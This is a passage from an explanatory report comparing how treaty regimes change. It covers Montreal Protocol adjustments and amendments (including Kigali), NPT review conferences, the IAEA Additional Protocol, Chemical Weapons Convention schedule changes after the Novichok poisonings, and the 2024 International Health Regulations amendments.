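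If the parties have never voted on an adjustment, no government has yet been bound by one it formally opposed. The adjustments are therefore strong evidence that states will accept binding changes without ratifying them, but much weaker evidence that they will obey changes they voted against.

The possibility of a vote may still have mattered. Under a consensus rule, a single government can block a decision indefinitely. When the others can outvote it, a government does better to drop its objection in return for an exemption or a later deadline while it still has something to offer. The long delays for developing countries and the exemptions for essential uses look like bargains of this kind. But states that expect to meet every year also have other reasons to accommodate each other, and it is impossible to tell from the outcomes alone which reason was decisive.

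### What the procedure contributed

Several features of Article 2(9) may explain this record, including its narrow scope. The parties may change the ratings, limits and dates for chemicals already on the list, but adding a chemical or creating a new kind of duty requires a formal amendment. A government that ratified the Protocol therefore knew which industries later adjustments could affect. Without this restriction, few parliaments would have agreed in advance to be bound.

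The parties still resist widening the Protocol's scope, even when a proposal is only for a study. At a meeting in July 2026, Lesotho asked for further scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that the Protocol does not control. It withdrew the request during the meeting but said that it might try again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

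The narrow scope made the range of possible decisions predictable, but a decision within it could still cost a particular firm a great deal. Going from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out, for example, made every CFC factory obsolete.

The absence of ratification is the feature most clearly attributable to the adjustment procedure. Under Article 2(9), once the parties have adopted an adjustment, it takes effect without further action by any government, so the inaction that has stalled the IAEA's amendments cannot stop it. This is why adjustments gain legal force soon after adoption. It does not explain why the parties were willing to adopt strict limits, and it may even have made some governments more careful, since they could not vote for a cut and then quietly fail to ratify it.

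Another common explanation is the parties' trust in their scientific advisers, which Article 2(9) only partly accounts for. The Protocol requires regular assessments and makes them the basis for adjustments, but no clause could guarantee that governments would believe them. The assessment panels published their first reports in 1989, and the first adjustments followed a year later.

The three panels seem to have earned that trust through their work. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the environmental effects of its loss, and the third technology and economics. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the technology panel alone has over 150 volunteer experts who write up to 18 reports a year. Panel members also answer delegates' questions in the small groups that draft decisions. A government that doubts a date can ask the experts directly before the negotiation begins.

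The panels' independence matters most when the evidence is unwelcome. For years, emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making an HCFC, have exceeded the amounts governments report. The panels put the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes in 2023, and the science panel estimated that 30% to 50% of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China. Chinese delegates replied that they were working to find the sources and asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions. The parties asked the panels for another update, although some delegates feared lasting damage to trust if nobody explained the gap soon.

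### What came from outside it

The Protocol's exceptions suggest that the availability of substitutes, which had nothing to do with the procedure, mattered a great deal. The parties used the same voting rule and the same panels for every chemical, yet the results differed. HCFCs could replace CFCs in many uses, and the parties tightened the CFC schedule twice in three years. Farmers had fewer alternatives to methyl bromide. The parties tightened its schedule too, but they allowed exemptions for critical uses and left its use for quarantine outside the limits. Airlines still carry halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft, more than 30 years after richer countries stopped producing halons for ordinary use, because nothing works as well.

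The availability of substitutes helps to explain the adjustments, but it was also partly a result of them. A firm has more reason to invest in a substitute when it knows that the old chemical will soon be illegal, and adjustments made that prospect credible. Substitution also did harm, because manufacturers in turn replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

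Trade restrictions kept states inside the system. The parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from states outside the Protocol from 1990, and exports to those states from 1993. A state outside the Protocol could avoid the bans only by showing that it complied with the controls anyway. Most countries would have lost their suppliers by staying out and gained no useful freedom in return. Every eligible state had joined by 2008.

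The trade bans gave states a reason to join the Protocol. They do not directly explain why members agreed to stricter limits, but they did make it harder to escape those limits by leaving. A government that left over a new limit would lose access to lawful trade in the chemicals it wanted to keep using. This made the lack of an opt-out much more credible than it would have been without the bans.

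The parties can restrict trade with their own members too. They first did so in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs after it had repeatedly exceeded its limits and ignored warnings at three earlier meetings. The 2007 adjustment set the schedule for those limits, so the parties evidently treat adjusted limits as seriously as the original ones.

Money is the remaining explanation. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The amendment also recognised that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because of inadequate help, the parties must consider its case at their next meeting and may not begin proceedings against it in the meantime.

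The Fund cannot explain why the Copenhagen round was so strict, because the 1996 deadline for CFCs applied only to richer countries, which receive no money from the Fund. It better explains the later rounds of 1995, 1997 and 2007, when developing countries accepted their own limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide. By then the Fund was paying for projects. This timing does not prove that the money was decisive, but many of these governments would have had little reason to agree without it. The Fund still supports the switch away from HFCs. By October 2026 it had approved plans in 91 countries, and almost all parties had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

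The parties recently cut this support. For 2024 to 2026 they had given the Fund a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali that November. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The total is 28% less than the previous budget and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

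Developing countries that feel short-changed can together block an adjustment, because the amendment that promised them money also requires a majority of them to support any adjustment adopted by vote. Richer states that want faster cuts in the 2030s will therefore probably have to pay for them.

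## The Montreal Protocol's amendments: what an adjustment cannot do

The parties can adjust the limits on a chemical only if the Protocol already lists it. To list a new chemical or create a new kind of duty, they must amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They have adopted five amendments since 1990. Each of the first four took between 15 and about 23 years for every party to ratify, and some parties have not yet ratified the fifth.

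### Where adjustment stops

Article 9 of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), the Protocol's parent treaty, sets the rules for amendments. The parties must seek consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an amendment to the Protocol. An adjustment is harder to adopt by vote because it also needs a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. States need the protection of these extra majorities less for amendments, because they can decline to ratify an amendment they dislike.

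Each amendment so far has needed only twenty ratifications, about a tenth of today's membership, to enter into force. It then binds each further party ninety days after that party ratifies, as the depositary's notice in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out for the 1997 amendment. So no state or group of states can keep an amendment from the others if twenty are willing to ratify it.

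At the 1990 London meeting, the parties used an adjustment to set an end date for the CFCs and halons already on the list. They needed an amendment to add more CFCs and the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to create the Multilateral Fund, and to change the voting rule.

The London Amendment, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, also extends the adjustment procedure to the chemicals it added. It gave richer countries until 2000 to give up carbon tetrachloride and until 2005 to give up methyl chloroform. In 1992 the parties used an adjustment to bring both dates forward to 1996. States that had ratified the amendment did not have to ratify the new dates.

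An adjustment cannot bind a state that has not accepted the amendment that added the substance being adjusted. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added HCFCs and methyl bromide to the Protocol, but China did not ratify it until April 2003. The methyl bromide adjustments of 1995 and 1997 therefore did not bind China when they came into force.

The layout of the Protocol's 1993 handbook shows the difference between adjustments and amendments. Where an adjustment had replaced part of the 1987 text, the United Nations (1993) printed only the new wording. For the London Amendment, it printed the old and new wording together, because each still applied to some parties.

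### The five amendments

| Amendment | Main additions | Adopted | In force | Ratified by every party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | More CFCs, two solvents, the Multilateral Fund | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | By October 2013 (about 23 years) |
| Copenhagen | HCFCs and methyl bromide | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | October 2012 (20 years) |
| Montreal | Licences for trade in listed chemicals | September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | By November 2014 (17 years) |
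| Beijing | Limits on HCFC production, and a chemical used in fire extinguishers | December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | December 2014 (15 years) |
| Kigali | HFCs | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | Not yet, after 10 years |

*蒙特婁議定出締約國名單Status of Ratification* (2014), a copy of the UN's ratification table kept by Taiwan's government, lists the dates when the first four amendments entered into force. Ratification of all four became universal when Mauritania ratified the Beijing Amendment on 4 December 2014, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014). The State of Palestine has since joined the Protocol as its 198th party, but the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* does not include it among the 197 parties to the Copenhagen Amendment. Each new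 party can thus undo universal ratification until it accepts the amendments too.

States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment at very different times, according to the Treaty Collection. Canada was the twentieth to ratify, on 16 March 1994, which brought the amendment into force that June. Ten years after adoption, 142 parties had ratified. India and China followed in 2003, and Russia in December 2005. South Sudan was last, in October 2012, but it had been independent only since 2011, so the 20 years between adoption and the last ratification somewhat exaggerates the delay.

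The London Amendment gave states a reason not to delay accepting amendments. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party under the trade restrictions on that chemical, even if it is a party to the rest of the Protocol. A government can still refuse an amendment, but it may lose its foreign suppliers of the chemicals that amendment controls.

### One meeting, two procedures

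The Montreal meeting of September 1997 allows the closest comparison between the two procedures, because the same governments adopted adjustments and an amendment there within three days. The depositary announced both in a single notice on 5 December. The adjustments, including the earlier end date for methyl bromide, came into force on 5 June 1998 without ratification. The amendment came into force 17 months later, and only for the states that had ratified it. In October 2013, three of the Protocol's 197 parties had still not ratified it.

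This is close to a controlled comparison, because the membership, the expert panels and the state of the science were the same for both. But the parties did not choose between the procedures at random. Adjustments changed limits on chemicals that governments already regulated, with officials and laws in place, while amendments added new chemicals or duties, which governments would have needed longer to prepare for even without ratification.

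Some of the delay was also deliberate, because the Copenhagen Amendment could not enter into force before 1994, nor the Montreal Amendment before 1999, however quickly states ratified. The figures leave out the time governments spent negotiating before adoption. Governments may well bargain longer over an adjustment that will bind them automatically than over an amendment they can decline to ratify.

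These differences could explain a few years' delay, but hardly the longest waits. Mauritania ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 2005 and then took more than nine years to ratify the Beijing Amendment, which was already in force. It more likely gave ratification a low priority, as members seem to have done with the IAEA's amendments, than spent nine years preparing. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that fails to ratify leaves only its own country outside the amendment, whereas under the IAEA Statute the inaction of 61 members keeps an amendment from taking effect for any member.

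### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment. Listing them would not have been enough, because the Protocol measured substances by how much they deplete ozone, and HFCs would have rated zero. The Kigali Amendment counts them by their warming effect instead. It extended the ozone treaty to a climate problem that the treaty had helped to create.

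Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The parties took seven years to agree, more than three times as long as the amendment then took to enter into force. Skipping ratification would not have shortened the negotiations.

The compromise gave different groups of countries different schedules. Each country's limits are percentages of a baseline, which combines its average HFC consumption in certain years with part of the baseline for its HCFC limits. The European fluorocarbon industry sets out the formulas on its web page *Kigali Amendment*:

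| Group | Baseline | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | HFC average for 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | HFC average for 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | HFC average for 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

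Suppose a country consumed an average of 100 units of HFCs in its baseline years and has an HCFC baseline of 60 units, both measured by warming effect. Under India's formula, the country's baseline would be 100 + 0.65 × 60, or 139. The 2028 freeze would then let it consume 39% more HFCs than it did in the baseline years. Under the richer countries' formula, the baseline would be 109, and the first cut would lower the limit to 98.

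The formulas for developing countries also use years that came after the negotiations, so a country could earn a higher limit by using more HFCs in those years. Negotiators presumably accepted this to reach an agreement. The extra HFC allowance also had a practical purpose, because these countries were still replacing HCFCs and needed a substitute.

Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago took the number of ratifications of the Kigali Amendment past twenty on 17 November 2017, 13 months after its adoption. IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019) reported that 65 countries had ratified by the time it came into force. The larger economies took longer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists Russia in October 2020, China in June 2021, India in September 2021 and the United States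 on 31 October 2022.

The United States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 15 months but took six years to ratify the Kigali Amendment. China and India each took more than ten years to ratify Copenhagen and about five to ratify Kigali. The procedure was the same both times, so the difference must come from domestic politics, the terms of the amendments or the funding offered.

The Ozone Secretariat had urged every party to ratify the Kigali Amendment by October 2026, its tenth anniversary. By mid-November, 176 of the 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica. The Copenhagen Amendment had far fewer ratifications at the same age. Kigali's total was 155 in October 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023). At that pace of about seven a year, the remaining 22 parties would need roughly three more years.

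Ten of the 22 have had war on their territory since 2016: Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Myanmar, Palestine, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that an Iranian official told the parties in November 2026 that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's infrastructure had delayed ratification. Jamaica, Monaco and Qatar are also among the 22, and war does not explain why they have not ratified.

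The states outside the amendment have lost little by not ratifying so far, because its trade provisions do not apply until 1 January 2033, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Those that depend on imported HFCs will have a stronger reason to ratify as that date approaches.

### The objection from legislatures

Ratification is slow partly because it usually gives a legislature the chance to reject a change. Adjustments remove that chance, so officials at a meeting abroad can tighten the legal limits on a country's industries.

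American judges considered a related problem in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide subject to three layers of rules. The Copenhagen Amendment had brought it under the Protocol. The 1997 adjustment required richer countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The parties then took "decisions" on how much each country could have for those uses and the conditions for granting them. The case concerned only these decisions.

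In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from stocks. They had also decided that governments should permit new production only where existing stocks fell short.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and also let other users draw on the stocks. Evidence suggested that the American stockpile was at least as large as the year's whole allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for breaking the parties' decisions. The group's expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

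In August 2006, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Randolph wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Edwards wrote a concurrence. Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided this constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments can enforce in negotiations but American courts cannot.

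Randolph gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

The ruling does not apply to adjustments. Both sides in the case accepted that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". Edwards called the holding "precise and limited". The court also described the 1997 phase-out date as part of the Protocol and explained how Congress had responded to it. The heading "not in force for the United States" on one copy of those adjustments is therefore probably a mistake.

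Randolph's concern could still apply to adjustments. A lawyer might argue that Congress gives away lawmaking power when it adopts rules that an international meeting has yet to write. The court did not have to decide this question, because it did not treat the decisions as law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that legal commentators quickly took up the court's remarks about delegation.

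The main reply is that states consented to the procedure in advance. The US Senate approved the Protocol in 1988 with the adjustment clause in it, and Congress wrote future adjustments into domestic law two years later. Both could see how much power they were delegating, because the procedure covers only listed chemicals. HFCs were not listed, so the parties needed an amendment to control them, and each country had to decide whether to ratify it.

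This reply is strong for the legislature that consented but weaker for later ones. A parliament elected decades later is bound by limits that neither it nor the consenting legislature has seen, and under international law it can escape them only if the country leaves the whole Protocol. The parties' habit of deciding by consensus protects governments more than parliaments, because a minister can resist an adjustment at the meeting but can also agree to one that the legislature at home would have rejected.

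Congress has taken back some control over methyl bromide. In 1998 it ordered the EPA to phase the chemical out on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October that year. If the parties later tightened that schedule, the law would not let the EPA follow them without new action by Congress. The stricter limit would still bind the United States under the treaty, so Congress would risk a breach by holding to the 1998 schedule.

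## Other ways treaties have changed: supplementary agreements, review conferences and objection procedures

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust its limits quickly because each accepted the adjustment procedure in advance. In other fields, governments have changed treaty regimes by holding regular review conferences, signing supplementary agreements one state at a time, and using objection procedures, under which a change takes effect unless states object within a set time.

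### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its review conferences

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article VIII makes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty very hard to amend. Any party may propose an amendment, and a conference meets to consider it if a third of the parties (64 of today's 191) request one. Approval takes a majority of all the parties, or 96, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. The amendment enters into force only after the same number of parties, again including all of those states, have ratified it.

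The five nuclear-weapon states normally sit on the 35-member Board, and so does India, which never joined the treaty. About 34 states therefore have a veto, which each can use at either stage. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying a given amendment, the probability that all 34 would ratify it is 0.95^34, or about 17%. With only five vetoes, as under the UN Charter, it would be 77%.

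Even if nobody used these vetoes, an amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it, so up to 95 parties could remain bound by the old text. The parties have never amended the treaty.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet regularly to review it, whereas the UN Charter's review conference still has no date. Article VIII of the treaty required a first review conference after five years and lets a majority of the parties request another every five years. The parties have held eleven since 1975, and four of these (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) agreed on a final document reviewing the treaty. Such documents are political commitments and do not change the treaty's text. In 2000, for example, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, with no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

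The 1995 conference had a stronger legal power. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Article X allowed a majority of the parties to make this decision, and no state had to ratify the result. When the parties met in New York in April and May 1995, more than 100 of the 178 had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension. The conference recorded that a majority supported indefinite extension and adopted it without a vote.

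In return for the extension, states that doubted the nuclear powers' commitment to disarmament got a set of disarmament goals, a plan for stronger reviews, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, all adopted at the same conference. These promises were political, whereas the extension was legally binding. A 25-year extension would have required the parties to decide again in 2020, and states without nuclear weapons could have used that decision to ask what the nuclear powers had done to disarm. They gave up that opportunity by choosing an indefinite extension.

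The first draft of the 2026 conference's final document stated that indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had dropped this sentence by the fourth version. They also dropped criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, and references to North Korea and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

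The fourth version failed too. One paragraph, bracketed to show that it was disputed, said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran on 28 February, two months before the conference opened, and the two sides clashed over Iran's nuclear programme throughout the conference. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) noted that he did not name the countries responsible. The American delegate blamed Iran, while Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to justify unlawful attacks.

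The United States then proposed to save the seven paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia rejected it and China objected to picking out one part of the package, so the paragraphs were not adopted. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran among the countries that blocked the proposal.

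This was the third failure in a row. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The 2015 conference broke down over the proposed Middle Eastern zone, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over its references to the occupied nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia. Goodman's advice would be hard to follow, because Iran's compliance is a regional issue but also concerns whether a party is keeping the treaty's central promise, and a review conference would have little to examine if it left such questions out.

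All the treaty's obligations remain in force despite these failures, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, pointed out. But no conference has agreed on a full final document since 2010, and the next one meets in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the 2026 draft as very modest, since it would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. A fixed timetable makes governments meet, but they may still fail to agree when any one of them can block the result.

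### The Model Additional Protocol

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the Agency. Iraq had such an agreement in the 1980s. Inspectors checked the material and sites that Iraq declared, while Iraq secretly built a programme to enrich uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered the programme, part of which was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly.

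In 1995 the Agency's Board of Governors approved measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples in places that inspectors could already enter. Wider powers needed each state's consent, so in May 1997 the Board approved a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Agency then offered to states one by one. Because inspections are based on these separate agreements, nobody had to amend the Agency's Statute.

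The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol gives the IAEA more access to information and sites, so it can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. A state must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including the manufacture of sensitive equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more kinds of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check that the reports are complete.

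Each protocol needs the Board's approval, and the state must then sign it and bring it into force. The time this takes varies enormously, as examples from IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) show:

| State | Signed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | September 1997 | December 1997 | Under 3 months |
| Armenia | September 1997 | June 2004 | Almost 7 years |
| Andorra | January 2001 | December 2011 | Almost 11 years |
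| Angola | April 2010 | April 2010 | Same day |
| Algeria | February 2018 | Not by the end of 2024 | More than 6 years so far |

Algeria had also waited more than 13 years to sign after the Board approved its protocol in September 2004.

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the inspection agreement, and Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had neither.

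The total of 137 is nearly twice the 70 acceptances that the IAEA's stalled Board amendment has collected. An Additional Protocol takes effect in each country as soon as that country accepts it, so a government that wants to reassure its neighbours or trading partners can do so without waiting for 120 others.

The 137 also exceed the 121 acceptances that an amendment to the Statute would need today. In principle, then, an amendment with similar support might have required wider inspections for every member. But some of the 137 may not be IAEA members, and some governments that accepted the protocol for themselves might have refused to impose it on others. States with something to hide would also have fought a compulsory rule much harder than a voluntary one.

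Because uptake is voluntary, the states that most need inspecting can stay out. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It agreed to apply the protocol provisionally as part of the nuclear deal that took effect in January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol from the 23rd, according to a timeline from the American broadcaster KVIA. The Agency therefore lost the extra access in the country where other governments most wanted inspectors to have it.

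Other states object on principle. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for inspections because it is voluntary. The site also quotes a draft NPT conference document, which calls joining "the sovereign decision of any State" but adds that a protocol is a legal obligation once in force. South Africa supports universal membership but accepts that states are free to refuse. Brazil's position has some force, since a state that joined the NPT on one set of inspection terms did not promise to accept wider ones, but by the same argument any state could keep the inspection rules that failed in Iraq.

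Even a narrow correction can take decades by this route. States with very little nuclear material may sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual inspection rules. In 2005 the Board decided the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Five states switched to it in 2024, and 15 still had the old text, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those 15 are complying, which denies them a clean record, but they can keep the old text indefinitely.

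### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 parties meet in an annual conference, which is the main decision-making body, and a 41-member Executive Council handles business between sessions. Article XV sets out one procedure for amending the main text and a much easier one for technical changes to the annexes.

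If a third of the parties ask for it, a special conference considers amendments. An amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties, now 97, and no votes against. It comes into force for all parties once every state that voted in favour has ratified it.

This last condition means that the more support an amendment wins at the conference, the more governments can hold it up afterwards by doing nothing. If 97 states vote in favour and the rest abstain, the amendment needs 97 ratifications, but if all 193 vote in favour, it needs 193. A state that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to be seen opposing it can vote in favour and then never ratify. A state that abstains has no further say but will still be bound.

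Technical changes follow an objection procedure with fixed time limits:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a party does object, the annual conference decides. It seeks consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.
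5. An approved change normally comes into force for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

A technical change can therefore still be approved after an objection, but no longer by silence. If nobody objects, a proposal can become binding on all 193 parties in about a year without ratification.

The parties use this procedure for all changes to the Convention's lists of chemicals, or "schedules". Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few peaceful uses. States must declare the facilities that make them, keep quantities very small and admit inspectors.

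In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No Novichok was on the Convention's schedules. Using one to poison people was already illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. But states did not have to declare small-scale production of unlisted agents such as Novichoks.

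Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed in October 2018 to add two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019. At least one state objected, so the proposal went to the annual conference in November, as Article XV requires. Without an objection, it would have been approved by about mid-April and in force by about October.

Russia had meanwhile proposed a list of its own. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, with part of the Russian one removed. The new entries were the first additions to the schedules since the Convention was written. They came into force on 7 June 2020, just over six months after adoption and about 20 months after the first proposal.

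The objection caused a delay of roughly eight months. The parties may have needed that time to reach a deal, since Russia and the Western states each secured entries of their own. The possibility of a two-thirds vote probably encouraged compromise, because a state that held out too long might have lost the vote and got nothing.

The updated list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in Siberia. The Convention's inspectors identified a nerve agent in his samples that was structurally similar to two of the new entries but was not itself listed. An objection procedure can update a list quickly, but 193 governments still cannot act as fast as a determined user can alter a molecule.

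The parties also cannot use this procedure for the most sensitive matters, such as the rules on challenge inspections, which let one party demand a search of another's territory at short notice. Changing those rules would require a full amendment, which a state that feared being searched could defeat with one vote.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what governments must do to detect, report and contain dangerous outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted them under its constitution, which lets its assembly of member states make binding regulations on a few technical subjects, including quarantine. The regulations and any amendments bind every party that does not reject them within a set period. A party may also reject only part of an amendment, which WHO treats as a reservation. The reservation stands unless a third of the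 other parties object.

If one state objects to a change under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the change goes to the conference and is delayed for everyone, whereas a state that rejects a change to the International Health Regulations exempts only itself.

The COVID-19 pandemic led governments to seek a broad revision, starting with the timetable. In May 2022 the assembly cut the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting it from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected this change, so the old periods still applied to them.

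Governments then submitted more than 300 proposals to change the rest of the text. The assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", required each state to name a national authority to carry out the regulations, and set up a committee of all the parties to oversee how the regulations work. They also made fair access to vaccines and treatments a stated aim.

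WHO formally notified states on 19 September 2024. That set the deadline for rejections at 19 July 2025 and the date of entry into force at 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected the amendments:

| Main reason for rejecting | States |
|---|---|
| Parliament had to approve them first | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czechia, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines |
| Political objections | Argentina, Israel, Italy, the United States |

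When the amendments took effect, they bound 182 of the regulations' 196 parties, and none of those 182 had to send in an acceptance. The exceptions were the eleven, plus three other parties for which the older timetable set a date of 19 September 2026.

The American government said that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide, according to the US health department's statement *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025). It added that they would bind the United States despite its planned withdrawal from WHO unless the government rejected them. The text does not support the claim about lockdowns. The Director-General's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. South Centre (2025), a research body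 for developing countries, also finds that the amendments give WHO no new powers.

Germany rejected the amendments because of timing. Its constitution required a law to approve them, and the cabinet adopted a bill only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline, so parliament could not have finished in time. Under the old 18-month period, Germany and the other six would have had until March 2026. The shorter period brought the amendments into force sooner for most states but led some states that supported the amendments to reject them.

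A state may withdraw its rejection at any time by writing to the Director-General, and the amendments then bind it immediately. The seven said they would do so once their parliaments approved. The four with political objections may stay outside indefinitely. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency in the meantime, the rejecting states will not have accepted that level of alert. It is also unclear whether they may sit on the new committee, which is open to "all States Parties" but exists only under the amended text.

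The health amendments came into force partly because silence counted as consent, whereas the IAEA's Board amendment has stalled because silence does not count as acceptance. Some of the 182 governments probably gave the health amendments little thought. Counting their silence as consent is defensible because they had joined a system that works this way and had ten months to object. But silence shows less active support than 182 ratifications would.

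Governments also find an opt-out rule like this easier to accept for some subjects than for others. WHO's assembly can make regulations only on the subjects its constitution lists. When governments wanted wider commitments on sharing vaccines and the pathogens needed to make them, they negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and will bind only the states that ratify it.

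### Speed and reach

The table orders the changes by how long they took to gain legal force after adoption. Only the 1995 extension was not prompted by a particular crisis, because the NPT had set the date for the decision.

| Change | Time from adoption to legal force | Time from the event that prompted it | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
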